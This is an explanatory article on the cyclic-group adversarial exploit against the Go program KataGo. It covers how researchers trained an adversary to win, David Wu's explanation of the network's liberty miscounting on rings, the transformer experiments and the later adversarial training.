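# David J. Wu on the cyclic-group exploit in KataGo

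## What is the cyclic-group exploit?

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go, and it has been one of the strongest in the world since its release in 2019. David J. Wu created it while working at the trading firm Jane Street and is its main developer. Wu posts on Go forums as "lightvector" or "hexahedron".

In late 2022, researchers from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and several universities trained a program that played Go at roughly a beginner's level but beat KataGo in almost every game. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes the attack in full, calling the attacking program the adversary and the program under attack the victim.

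### The Go it depends on

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of one colour that connect, directly or in effect, form a group, and they live or die together. Each empty crossing next to a group is a liberty. When the opponent fills its last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Under the scoring KataGo mostly trains with, each player gets a point at the end for every crossing they occupy or surround.

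A group is safe from capture if it encloses two separate empty spaces, which Go players call eyes. One eye is not enough, because the opponent can fill in everything else around the group and then capture it by playing inside the eye. With two eyes, the opponent would have to fill both at once, which the rules do not allow.

When two opposing groups are next to each other and neither has two eyes or a safe neighbour to connect to, the result is a capturing race. Each side fills the other's liberties, and the side whose liberties run out first loses its stones. The group with more liberties usually wins, so a player who miscounts them can enter a losing race believing their group is safe.

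A cyclic group links back to itself in a large ring, with enemy stones inside. Most groups instead branch like a tree, so the connections leading outward from any stone eventually end. To survive, a cyclic group needs two eyes, a connection to safety, or a win in a capturing race, like any other group. Such rings are very uncommon in normal play.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the network to a human player's intuition and the search to reading ahead.

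The network takes in a board position and produces several outputs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes them in detail. The policy gives each possible next move a probability, which is high for moves that look good. The value estimates who will win. The ownership prediction estimates which player will own each point at the end of the game, and it is included to help the network learn. If the network lost a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss, but the error in the ownership prediction does.

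The researchers attacked convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, though Wu added some layers that pool information from the whole board. Transformer networks, in which a single layer can combine information from any points on the board, arrived only in 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* credits Wu and KataGo's other contributors for that release.

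The search then grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each step down the tree it follows the move c with the highest score on this formula:

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value found so far beyond that move, P(c) is the probability the policy assigns to it, n(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have been tried relatively little. KataGo examines a set number of positions, called visits, before each move, then generally plays the move it has tried most.

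So the network's judgement affects the search through both V and P. Searching corrects many of the network's mistakes, because the network often judges the position correctly a few moves later. Searching helps much less when the network misjudges every position until the stones are about to be captured.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training then adjusts the policy towards the moves that the search favoured and the value towards the actual winner. Wu's first main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers have supplied the computing power since late 2020, and KataGo's training site now lists more than 95 million games. Self-play on this scale can still leave a program with an easy way to lose.

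### The attack, move by move

A Go expert on the research team analyzed a typical game in which KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits per move, lost to the adversary. The adversary played a poor opening. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was already above 90%, and a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

1. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of four white stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement those stones were dead. Elsewhere it played low, near the edges, and left the centre to Black.
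2. Black surrounded the small white group, and the surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
3. From move 74 the adversary used its "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves it placed white stones around the outside of the ring, often without a direct answer from KataGo.
4. At move 189 the encirclement became inescapable. Until then Black had straightforward moves that would have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might have found them.

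The game went on for another 109 moves, with no way back for Black.

Until Black captures the stones in the middle, they take up space where the ring could otherwise make eyes, even if they look dead. Closing the ring is not necessarily a mistake. In one game that a human won with the same method, the attacker had set up the position by move 95 so that filling the gap in the ring was Black's best move. KataGo makes its fatal errors later, when the ring needs defending and it plays elsewhere.

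In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The last chance to save the game has usually passed well before then. In 25 sampled wins by an earlier version of the adversary against KataGo at low search, that chance came on average 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured. In 25 wins by the finished adversary against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The adversary's own estimates changed slowly in these games and were less confident than KataGo's throughout.

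### How the researchers trained the adversary

The team's first adversary won differently, by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game then ended under a computer scoring rule that doesn't remove stones a human would count as dead. A hard-coded ban on premature passing stopped this "pass attack" completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo and discovered the cyclic attack.

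The adversary had only the normal moves of placing a stone or passing. The researchers also let it submit any position to a copy of KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it could not see the network's internal weights. Anyone can query an open-source program this way.

The adversary's training resembled KataGo's own, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. When searching, it looked for good moves in the usual way on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it drew a move from KataGo's policy, so it planned against KataGo specifically. This model of its opponent left out KataGo's search but proved good enough.

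The adversary's network was small and started with random weights. Such a network would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little about winning, so the researchers used a curriculum of 28 stages. The first victim was an early, weak KataGo network with no search. The adversary moved on to a harder victim once it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages. The victims first used later networks and then larger searches, up to 131,072 visits per move.

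About 220 million training steps in, the adversary was capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of them not cyclic. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From around 270 million steps, the adversary relied mostly on cyclic groups. It didn't start beating the versions with search consistently until near 500 million steps, after it had learned to set traps that closed more moves before the capture.

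Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the researchers' estimate for training the KataGo network it attacked. That estimate is meant as a lower bound, so the true share is probably smaller. The training still took a lot of computing, mostly to run KataGo's large searches during practice games. The adversary needed less than 2% as many games as KataGo had played.

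### How often it won

The figures below come from the final, July 2023 version of the paper. They are for the strongest confidently rated KataGo network at the time of the main experiments, before Wu added cyclic positions to KataGo's training. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched against the pass attack | 1,048 | 100% |
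| 1 (no search) | unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched against the pass attack | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | unpatched | 50 | 72% |

Some sources give other figures. For example, Gleave and colleagues mention 94 wins in 100 games using 8% as much computing as KataGo. These figures match an earlier stage of the same adversary's training.

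Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is well beyond any human. The researchers based the second estimate on a chain of rating comparisons between programs, which assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The adversary is an exception to that assumption. But KataGo's estimated rating is over 600 points above the best human's at only 512 visits, so the conclusion depends little on the details of the comparisons.

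More search helps KataGo somewhat. The last two rows rest on 50 games each, too few to separate 82% from 72% with any confidence, but both rates are clearly below those at 4,096 visits. However, 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each at the last moment when it could still have won. Given 1 billion visits to find a saving move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

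Games tend to end with large margins. In the sample games against KataGo at 10 million visits on the project's page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes. In four of ten losses that the team's expert studied, it failed to capture the ring when correct play would have taken it immediately or on its next turn.

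### Losing to beginners, and teaching a human

The adversary plays poorly against people. Tony Wang, who co-wrote the paper and is a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team then ran it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. The researchers point out that these tests were flawed because the adversary planned its moves as though its human opponents were KataGo. They doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed much, since the adversary also does poorly against KataGo networks it was not trained on.

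Kellin Pelrine, another co-author and a strong amateur player, learned the exploit by studying the adversary's game records and then played it without a computer's help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot available on the server at the time. Pelrine captured the ring in the lost game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, according to *Human games*, another page of the project's website. Pelrine also beat KataGo running at 100,000 visits per move with a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament, and had some success against other Go programs.

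Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 three, then five, then nine free stones at the start, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, was given a two-stone head start against a much later KataGo in July 2026 and won by two games to one. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and building secure territory. Before the match, people in the Go world had thought that even one win would count as a success, according to the Yonhap report relayed in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

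## Did Wu accept it as a real failure, and on what evidence?

In public posts from December 2022 onwards, Wu accepted that the cyclic attack exposed a real error in how KataGo's network evaluates the board, and recalled finding the same error in other Go programs about two years earlier. Most of Wu's evidence comes from informal tests, in which Wu changed a few stones in a position and looked at how KataGo's predictions changed.

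### One misjudgement, two kinds of mistake

A post that is almost certainly Wu's calls the error a "consistent misevaluation" and advises readers to stop thinking of it as a weakness. It appeared some time after February 2023 in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online-Go forum. It uses the same three example positions, labelled A, B and C, that Wu had used on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post.

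Another user asked whether KataGo goes wrong only when it owns the ring, or also when its opponent does. The reply was that the word "weakness" makes this hard to answer, because it suggests something that shows up arbitrarily in some situations and not others. A misevaluation is more like a false belief. Once you know the belief, you can work out how someone who held it would act in any situation.

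In this case, KataGo overestimates how alive a cyclic group is, whoever owns it. It loses to the adversary because it plays elsewhere instead of defending its own cyclic group. The same error should also make KataGo treat an opponent's cyclic group as safe when KataGo could capture it. The post leaves the details of that second case to the reader.

A user in the thread had already reported a mistake of this kind around December 2022. In a position with similar circular shapes, KataGo had a chance to kill a large group of the adversary's but started a complicated fight or played elsewhere instead, which the user called the opposite mistake. A reply, possibly also by Wu, said that the evaluation of cyclic groups was "the core of the issue" and that errors about a concept usually go both ways. This fits the user's report, because if KataGo overrates every ring, it will think it is winning some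 lost games when the ring is its own, and the reverse when the ring is its opponent's. But one user's report is weak evidence that KataGo misjudges its opponent's rings, and nearly all the recorded losses involve its own.

Wu wasn't strict about the vocabulary. In February 2023 Wu also called the problem a "weakness", so the later advice is better read as a tip for reasoning about KataGo than as a correction of anyone's claims.

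### What Wu said, and when

On 7 November 2022, in *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, Wu called the researchers' first attack, the pass attack, valid and potentially interesting to people who study the robustness of machine learning. But Wu thought it had little practical interest for Go players, because it depended on a strict computer scoring rule that people don't use and worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. Wu added that the researchers had a decent chance of making it work against more search if they tried.

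Wu accepted the cyclic attack as a real failure. According to a post on Online-Go, Wu joined discussions of it on KataGo's GitHub page, in threads that started on 27 November and 16 December.

On 18 December Wu returned to the Life in 19x19 thread and raised neither of the earlier objections. Wu wrote that the problem was specifically groups that wrap back to themselves and, "as far as I know", nothing else. Wu said that the cause was not large capturing races or ko, a kind of fight in which the players take turns recapturing the same point, though both can be hard for Go programs. Wu said that people had known for a few years that Go programs often misjudged two-headed dragons, the Go term for rings that stay alive through eyes that would not count in an ordinary group. The new development was that someone had automated a program to aim for these shapes.

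Half an hour later Wu compared the problem to ladders. A ladder is a chase in which one player threatens to capture a group on every move while the group runs diagonally across the board. Beginners learn it early, but nobody had worked out how to get a strong network to understand it. KataGo's code works around this by telling the network when a ladder works, which Wu called cheating. Wu described the trouble with ladders as "also a failure to learn a beginner-level concept", where "also" implies that the cyclic-group problem is the same kind of failure. Wu wrote that if Go had contained something like ladders that was slightly more common and harder to work around, programs might not yet be clearly superhuman even in normal games.

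By February 2023 Wu had begun training KataGo on cyclic positions, and Pelrine's wins were in the news. On 18 February, Wu wrote in another Life in 19x19 thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), that the latest network had improved a lot but was "probably still quite exploitable". Wu also commented on LessWrong that month, opening one comment with "KataGo author here". On 20 February, Wu went further on Life in 19x19 and called the fault "fundamental to AlphaZero" when combined with standard convolutional networks. AlphaZero is DeepMind's method for training game-playing programs by self-play, and KataGo and many other Go programs build on it.

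### The same fault in other programs

Wu based the claim about AlphaZero on tests of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which are independent recreations of DeepMind's work. In the post of 20 February, Wu dates these tests to "like 2020 or 2021", when people first noticed the problem with cyclic groups. Wu ran the programs by hand on particular positions and looked at their policy and value predictions. All three programs badly misjudged the cyclic groups.

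These are recollections, and Wu gave no figures with them. In December 2022 Wu named only ELF and Leela Zero as examples, and on 20 February added MiniGo with an "I think". Wu seems to have known about the fault well before the adversary existed, so the attack confirmed a problem that Wu already believed in. Wu said it had been hard to train against because such groups are rare in professional games, so there were few natural examples. The adversary made it much easier to generate more.

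The adversary's own results, however, seemed to show that the cyclic attack was a problem specific to KataGo, and one commenter had already concluded this from the paper. Tony Wang, speaking for the research team, gave the figures on LessWrong. Against superhuman versions of each program, the adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, but only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF.

Wang thought even a 3.5% win rate was far too high. A player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated about 3,245, in the world's top 250. Leela Zero and ELF are stronger than any human, so winning that often against them should take at least the skill of a top professional. But the adversary loses to Wang, a weak amateur. Its wins against Leela Zero and ELF also came from the cyclic attack.

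Wu pointed instead to the adversary's training, which had been specifically against KataGo. The researchers then ran the adversary against the other programs with no further training. Wu accepted that some of the gap could come from differences in how the programs play. Two programs can misjudge a finished ring in the same way but choose different moves on the way there, and those moves might happen to make the ring easier or harder to form. But Wu thought the lack of training against the other programs probably mattered more, and predicted that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would beat them consistently too. Wang added that the adversary was also handicapped by planning its moves as though these programs were KataGo, but was not sure that fixing this would help.

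On this account, the win rates measure how well one adversary can lure each program into a ring, not how well the program judges the ring once it is there. Pelrine's play supports this distinction, because Pelrine used the cyclic attack by hand to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and a human can adapt the set-up to a new opponent in a way the adversary could not. Wang also pointed to a video in which two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudge cyclic positions, but cautioned that this does not prove anyone could force such positions in a real game. The commenter withdrew the objection. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has since listed Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to cyclic attacks, along with ELF, Leela Zero and Sai.

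### Breaking the ring

To find out which feature of these positions misleads KataGo, Wu edited them. On LessWrong, Wu illustrated the result with three kinds of position:

- In position A, one group surrounds an enemy group and links back to itself, so the ring is closed.
- In positions B and C, one group also surrounds an enemy group, but it does not link back to itself.

KataGo consistently misjudges positions like A but has no trouble with positions like B and C. The comparison works because a player can break a ring without letting the stones inside escape. This is done with a crosscut, a small square of two black and two white stones with each colour on opposite corners, so that neither the ring's stones nor the enemy's connect at that point. Wu reported that breaking the ring this way removed the misjudgement in many positions where the adversary had caused one.

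These edits count against the idea that KataGo mistakes the inside of the ring for an eye. The suspicion is natural because the enemy stones inside often look dead, and one Online-Go user had suggested in late 2022 that KataGo assumes they are dead and overlooks how many liberties they have. But B and C also contain enemy stones in what could pass for an eye, and KataGo judges those positions correctly. The Online-Go post that discusses the three positions points out that players surround enemy stones all the time in ordinary games. Closed rings, like the error, are very rare.

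One LessWrong commenter doubted Wu's theory that KataGo miscounts the liberties (empty points) of a ring, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this was evidence for the theory. KataGo copes with interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must make the difference. The location of the liberties does not seem to matter, since Wu got the same results for all three positions whether most of the liberties were outside the surrounding group or shared with the group inside.

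Not every loop of stones causes trouble. KataGo handles the loop around a one-point eye well, for example. Another Online-Go user noticed this and suggested that a loop matters only when it has a significant number of enemy stones on both sides, or perhaps when both areas are fairly big. The edits fit that suggestion, but they don't show how large a loop has to be before KataGo misjudges it.

This is a good way to test for a cause, since each edit changes one feature and leaves the rest of the fight unchanged. The main limitation is that Wu chose the positions and described the results as consistent without saying how many there were. A set of cyclic test positions, apparently also Wu's, is available in the Online-Go thread, so readers can try KataGo or another program on them.

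### What the ownership predictions add

Wu relied mainly on KataGo's ownership prediction, which shows directly whether the network expects a particular group to live or die.

In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu described watching this prediction while making small changes to a position, such as cutting a connection, filling in an eye or adding a liberty. Across many positions, the big error appeared when Wu added the connection that closed the ring. Surrounding one or more groups did not cause it alone, and neither did changing whether the neighbouring groups were alive or dead, as long as the change did not affect who should win the capturing race.

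Wu also described much older experiments with small networks, which had too few convolutional layers for information to travel across the whole board. Wu checked the ownership predictions along the length of large groups with one or two eyes. Up to some distance from the eyes, the networks predicted with high confidence that the stones would live. Beyond that distance the predictions were no longer confident, even though the stones were all solidly connected and could only live or die together.

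These experiments suggest that a convolutional network works out whether a group is alive by passing information along it step by step, although they were not about rings. Wu's explanation of the cyclic error depends on the network working this way.

### "Definitely it's not proven!"

Robert Jasiek, a Go theorist who had started the *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* thread, doubted Wu's claim that all these programs "share the same misgeneralization" about the life and death of groups. He asked how Wu could know that a network has any concept of such groups, that it generalises about them, or what the generalisation is. He also asked whether this was all guesswork about a black box, since nobody had reverse-engineered the networks to find these concepts.

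"Definitely it's not proven!" Wu replied, then gave the evidence from the ownership predictions and the shallow networks. Wu had two other reasons for thinking the general picture was right. Researchers have studied in detail how image-recognition networks work internally, and convolutional Go networks use the same kinds of layers and operations. A colleague of Wu's had also done a little unpublished work on the activity inside a KataGo network. Wu agreed that much of the rest was "guessed" interpretation, but thought it was probably right at a high level, with many details of the mechanism still unknown.

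Jasiek had a point about the mechanism, because several different internal procedures could produce the same mistaken predictions. His challenge is much weaker against the claim that KataGo misjudges large rings, which anyone can check by comparing its ownership prediction for a ring with what happens to the ring under correct play.

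## How did Wu explain the failure?

Wu thinks KataGo overrates large rings for two reasons. The easiest way for a convolutional network to count a group's liberties goes wrong when the group links back to itself, and positions that would expose the mistake almost never come up in training. He gave a simple version of this explanation in December 2022 and a fuller one on LessWrong in February 2023.

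### Passing totals along a group

A convolutional network stores a set of numbers for every point on the board. Most of KataGo's layers recalculate each point's numbers from the three-by-three square around it. Each of these layers can carry information only one point further, from neighbour to neighbour, which Wu compared to a game of telephone. The network also learns each layer separately, so training has to find every step needed to carry information a long way.

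In the December version of his explanation, posted in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu gave what he called an oversimplified account. The network in effect starts anywhere on a group and counts eyes and liberties in every direction until it reaches the ends. If it counts two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, it treats the group as alive. A large ring has no end, so the network counts the same eyes and liberties repeatedly.

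The February version explains how a convolutional network could count like this. Some of the numbers at each point would hold running totals of liberties, one for each direction, and the network would never send a total back the way it came. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own to the north, and totals of 3 and 1 arrive from the east and west, the network passes 4 on to the west and 2 on to the east.

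A made-up example shows why this works on most groups. Take a middle stone with three others attached to it, like a T. The outer stones have 1, 2 and 3 liberties and the middle stone has none, so the group has 6. (To keep it simple, no liberty touches two stones.)

1. In the first layer, the totals 1, 2 and 3 arrive at the middle stone and add up to 6.
2. In the second layer, each outer stone receives the total from the other two. The stone with 1 liberty receives 2 + 3 = 5, which again makes 6.
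3. Further layers change nothing, because the group has no stones beyond the outer three.

If a large ring has 6 liberties, a total going clockwise reaches 6 after one lap. The total doesn't record which liberties it includes, so the network adds the same ones again and reaches 12 after a second lap. The same happens to a total going anticlockwise. In a capturing race against a group with 8 liberties, the ring then looks like it is winning when it is losing. Counting a single eye twice could be even worse, because the ring would then look safe without having to win a race.

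A real network has a fixed number of layers, so totals cannot literally grow "endlessly", as Wu put it. The KataGo network the researchers attacked has 40 blocks. If each block contains two three-by-three layers, as in the design Wu published in 2020, information can travel about 80 points. That would allow more than two laps of a ring of 30 stones, but only if the network used every layer for counting. This rough calculation, which is not Wu's, suggests that double counting is at least possible.

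### Two ways to count liberties

One LessWrong commenter thought it significant that KataGo had failed to learn something as clear as a liberty. Wu replied that there are two simple ways to define the liberty count, and that ordinary games contain very little evidence about which is right.

The first is the number of different empty points next to the group. If E(s) is the set of empty points next to a stone s, the count for a group of k stones is the size of all these sets combined:

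L = |E(s₁) ∪ E(s₂) ∪ … ∪ E(sₖ)|

Each empty point counts once, however many of the group's stones it touches.

The second is a sum that spreads out from one stone to its neighbours. In symbols (Wu described it in words), the total T for a stone s, reached from a stone p, is:

T(s, p) = |E(s)| + the sum of T(n, s) over every connected neighbour n except p − a correction for shared liberties

The correction accounts for empty points that touch the group from more than one side. If the correction is accurate, the two counts agree on any group that branches like a tree. On a ring, the second count never finishes, because leaving out p stops it from turning back but not from going around the ring again.

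The first definition is more elegant mathematically, but Wu thought the second was easier to carry out. To handle rings correctly, the second method has to keep track of every point it has visited, which takes up more of the network's capacity. Wu noted that programmers easily make the same mistake when writing code to explore a network of connections, so that the code works on trees but fails on loops. Wu hypothesized, "without explicit evidence or confirmation", that KataGo had learned the second method.

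### Why ordinary games don't correct the mistake

The tiny ring around a one-point eye causes no trouble because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Such rings are also extremely common, and the network has to recognise them to tell whether a group has two eyes.

Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for some other reason probably arise in less than 0.1% of games. He based this on top professional play, where a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news in the Go world. Wu had pointed out in December that even when a ring does form, it often has enough eyes or liberties to survive, so a faulty count still gives the right answer. He also took the network's rapid response to added cyclic positions as a sign that such positions had been very rare before.

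This estimate is rough because KataGo learns from its own games, and Wu gave no count of the rings in them. If even 0.1% of the 4.2 million games in KataGo's first main run contained one, that would be 4,200 games, so its training data may have included quite a few. But the network would learn little from those games unless one side captured the ring. Both sides use the same network in self-play, so if it wrongly evaluates a vulnerable ring as safe, the attacker may never try to capture it. The ring's survival would then seem to confirm the error. This is speculation, but it would make the natural examples less useful than their number suggests.

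Wu was more than 70% confident in the general claim that "convnets + data scarcity" are the main reason for the failure. Wu allowed that the details, including the exact counting method, could be wrong and that other effects might also play a part.

### Complications in KataGo's design

KataGo has two features that complicate this picture. Wu described both in the 2020 paper on the program, but the LessWrong comments mention neither.

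Wu added global pooling layers to KataGo's usual convolutional design. In two or three of its blocks, the network takes some of the numbers stored at each point, calculates their average and maximum over the board, and uses the results to adjust other numbers everywhere. Some information can therefore cross the board in a single step instead of passing between neighboring points. However, the adjustment is the same at every point, so it is poorly suited to keeping a separate count for each group. Wu's explanation probably still holds, though it doesn't cover every way information moves through the network.

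The other feature fits Wu's explanation less well. KataGo's code marks every stone that has one, two or three liberties and includes these marks in the network's input. The code counts correctly on rings too, so the network does not need to relay totals to know that a solidly connected ring has three or fewer liberties. Double counting could still mislead the network when the ring has more than three liberties, or when it consists of several chains that are connected only in effect.

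The marks don't guarantee good judgement, either. Wang and colleagues describe how the adversary, when it was still capturing mostly non-cyclic groups, surrounded them with kos and with single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. KataGo, playing without search, often then filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and lost both. This suggests that the network has trouble with the liberties of large groups, not only rings, and that rings are the case where even a deep search doesn't correct it.

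### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in the network's internal activity. They compared positions containing a closed ring with nearly identical ones in which they had broken the ring by recolouring one or two stones or moving a stone by one point. They chose changes that did not alter the best move or the status of any group.

At layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels (numbers that the network stores for every point) had values that differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was closed. The same channels stood out when the researchers gave one cyclic position to both the original network and a later one trained on such positions. The difference was fainter when the ring was really alive, and it disappeared in a check where the ring was broken in both versions.

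This supports Wu's finding that closing the ring is what matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts anything twice. The original and retrained networks already differed in earlier layers, especially around layers 21 and 22, so the researchers cautioned that layer 26 might not be the root of the problem, even though the effect is strongest there. These channels might just track who is winning, for example, which would also explain the fainter signal for living rings.

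In the LessWrong discussion where Wu posted, Haoxing Du, who had studied the inside of Leela Zero's network, thought it was probably not hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. But Du said that one group of researchers had looked into a problem related to liberty counting and had not got very far. A comment that is apparently Wu's appears under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an Alignment Forum post about Leela Zero. It warns that overcounting could depend on the context and might not always be consistent, which might make the problem difficult to study.

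### Does a transformer have the same fault?

In February 2023, Wu had "genuinely no idea" whether a transformer would have the same fault, thought it "could go either way", and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go. If the telephone game causes the fault, a transformer might avoid it, because it doesn't need to relay information from point to point. Wu found it easier to see why a convolutional network would have the fault, but added that other designs might have it too.

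In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran the test by following a training recipe similar to KataGo's but replacing the convolutional part of the network with a vision transformer, a design originally developed for images. The network had 16 layers and took 563 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor to train. It learned only from its own self-play games, so it can't have picked up the fault from a convolutional program.

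The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computing. But the researchers estimated that with 32,768 visits per move, it played at the level of the best humans. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, reports that with 65,536 visits, the transformer won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other game to Ryan Li after falling behind in a complicated opening pattern, a known weak spot of Go programs. Li agreed to avoid the pattern in the rematch and lost.

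The original adversary, with no further training, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After more training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one of those games, the transformer closed its ring at move 248 and captured the stones inside at move 255. The adversary then played back into the space, and by move 283 the transformer had lost the ring. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a cyclic attack. The transformer also misjudged rings on 11-by-11 boards, where distance should be much less of an obstacle.

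Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution is not the cause of the problem, and wrote on their web page that the experiment rules it out as the root cause. The experiment shows that a network can have the fault without convolution. It does not show that convolutional networks' miscounting of rings has nothing to do with their design, because two kinds of network could make the same error in different ways. A transformer might even learn the same shortcut, because although it can look anywhere on the board, it still has a limited number of layers in which to work out which stones are connected. Tseng and colleagues left open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

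Still, the result weakens the architectural half of Wu's explanation, since the fault remained after the researchers removed the feature thought to cause it. It doesn't weaken the other half, because vulnerable rings were presumably rare in the transformer's self-play too. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. Tony Wang had earlier asked on LessWrong whether to blame convolution or AlphaZero-style training, and one commenter suggested it could be both.

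### A mixed network did better

A second experiment suggests a larger role for architecture. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer blocks. (David Wu was not on the team.) The team compared a version with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network with ten convolutional blocks, training both on the same million games between strong human players.

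The researchers took one position from each of 24 games that the cyclic adversary had played against KataGo, choosing positions where the ring was already on the board. The adversary played each position 30 times against each network. The attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. With 720 games for each network, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

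The team also measured how well each network predicted who would own the ring at the end. The predictions run from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network. If this is an average over the ring's stones, a network that always predicted 0, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1. So the convolutional network's predictions strongly favored the wrong player, while the mixed network's were, on average, about as far off as always predicting 0.

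Since both networks learned from the same games, the difference in design probably explains much of the improvement, which is evidence for Wu's view. But the mixed network was also the stronger player overall, which may have helped it save the ring. No one retrained the adversary to beat the mixed network, either. Retraining made the adversary far more effective against the vision transformer, so the mixed network might do much worse against one trained to beat it.

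The convolutional network also failed, and it had learned from human games, so the fault doesn't require self-play any more than it requires convolution. According to Wu, human games and self-play games both contain very few vulnerable rings.

### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. In May 2026, the project announced experimental support for training them in version 1.16.5. The first official version that could play with them followed on 29 July, and on 25 August the project uploaded the first transformers to its public training run and prepared to switch self-play to them. According to updates on KataGo's training site, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. By 15 September, the developers suspected that training problems were still holding the transformers back. The run's top-rated network is now a transformer.

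These updates don't mention cyclic groups. Even if the new networks handle them well, it will be hard to attribute that to the change of architecture, because the training run began including cyclic positions in December 2022, long before the transformers were introduced.

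## Did training on cyclic positions fix it?

Training on cyclic positions only partly fixed the problem. Within about five months, KataGo was beating the original adversary, even without search. But each time researchers trained a new adversary against an updated KataGo, the adversary found a slightly different cyclic group that worked.

Before the results came in, an Online-Go poster who is apparently Wu described two possible outcomes in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*. Cyclic groups might be like the faint, carefully chosen noise that makes image-recognition networks make absurd mistakes. Training on specific noise patterns protects a network against them, but leaves it just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. Or KataGo could learn its weaknesses one by one until nothing obvious was left, since every attack so far had fallen into a clear category. The poster leaned towards the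 second view, arguing that the network would only need roughly the right idea about rings because search would "fill in all the gaps and cracks".

### Games that start with a ring

In December 2022 Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions that already contained a cyclic group. KataGo then played both sides and learned from the game as usual. Wu called this a "very early experiment" in *Ars Technica article about go*. He had already used the same method, with positions from professional games, to correct other blind spots, including some ladders and a few complicated opening patterns.

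Wu wrote the first cyclic positions by hand, based on the adversary's strategy, and added others as online players found new arrangements that KataGo misjudged. Estimates of their share of self-play games vary:

- A post on Online-Go in December 2022 put it at roughly 0.08%, or one game in 1,250. Tseng and colleagues also give this as the starting figure.
- In February 2023 Wu put it at "a few tenths of a percent" on LessWrong. At 0.3%, that would be about one game in 333.
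- *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website about a network from May 2023, gives about 0.1%. This is probably the starting figure, rounded.

Wu apparently wrote in another post that every KataGo network with fewer than 20 blocks predates all blind-spot training. Those networks presumably still have the original fault.

### Learning backwards from the capture

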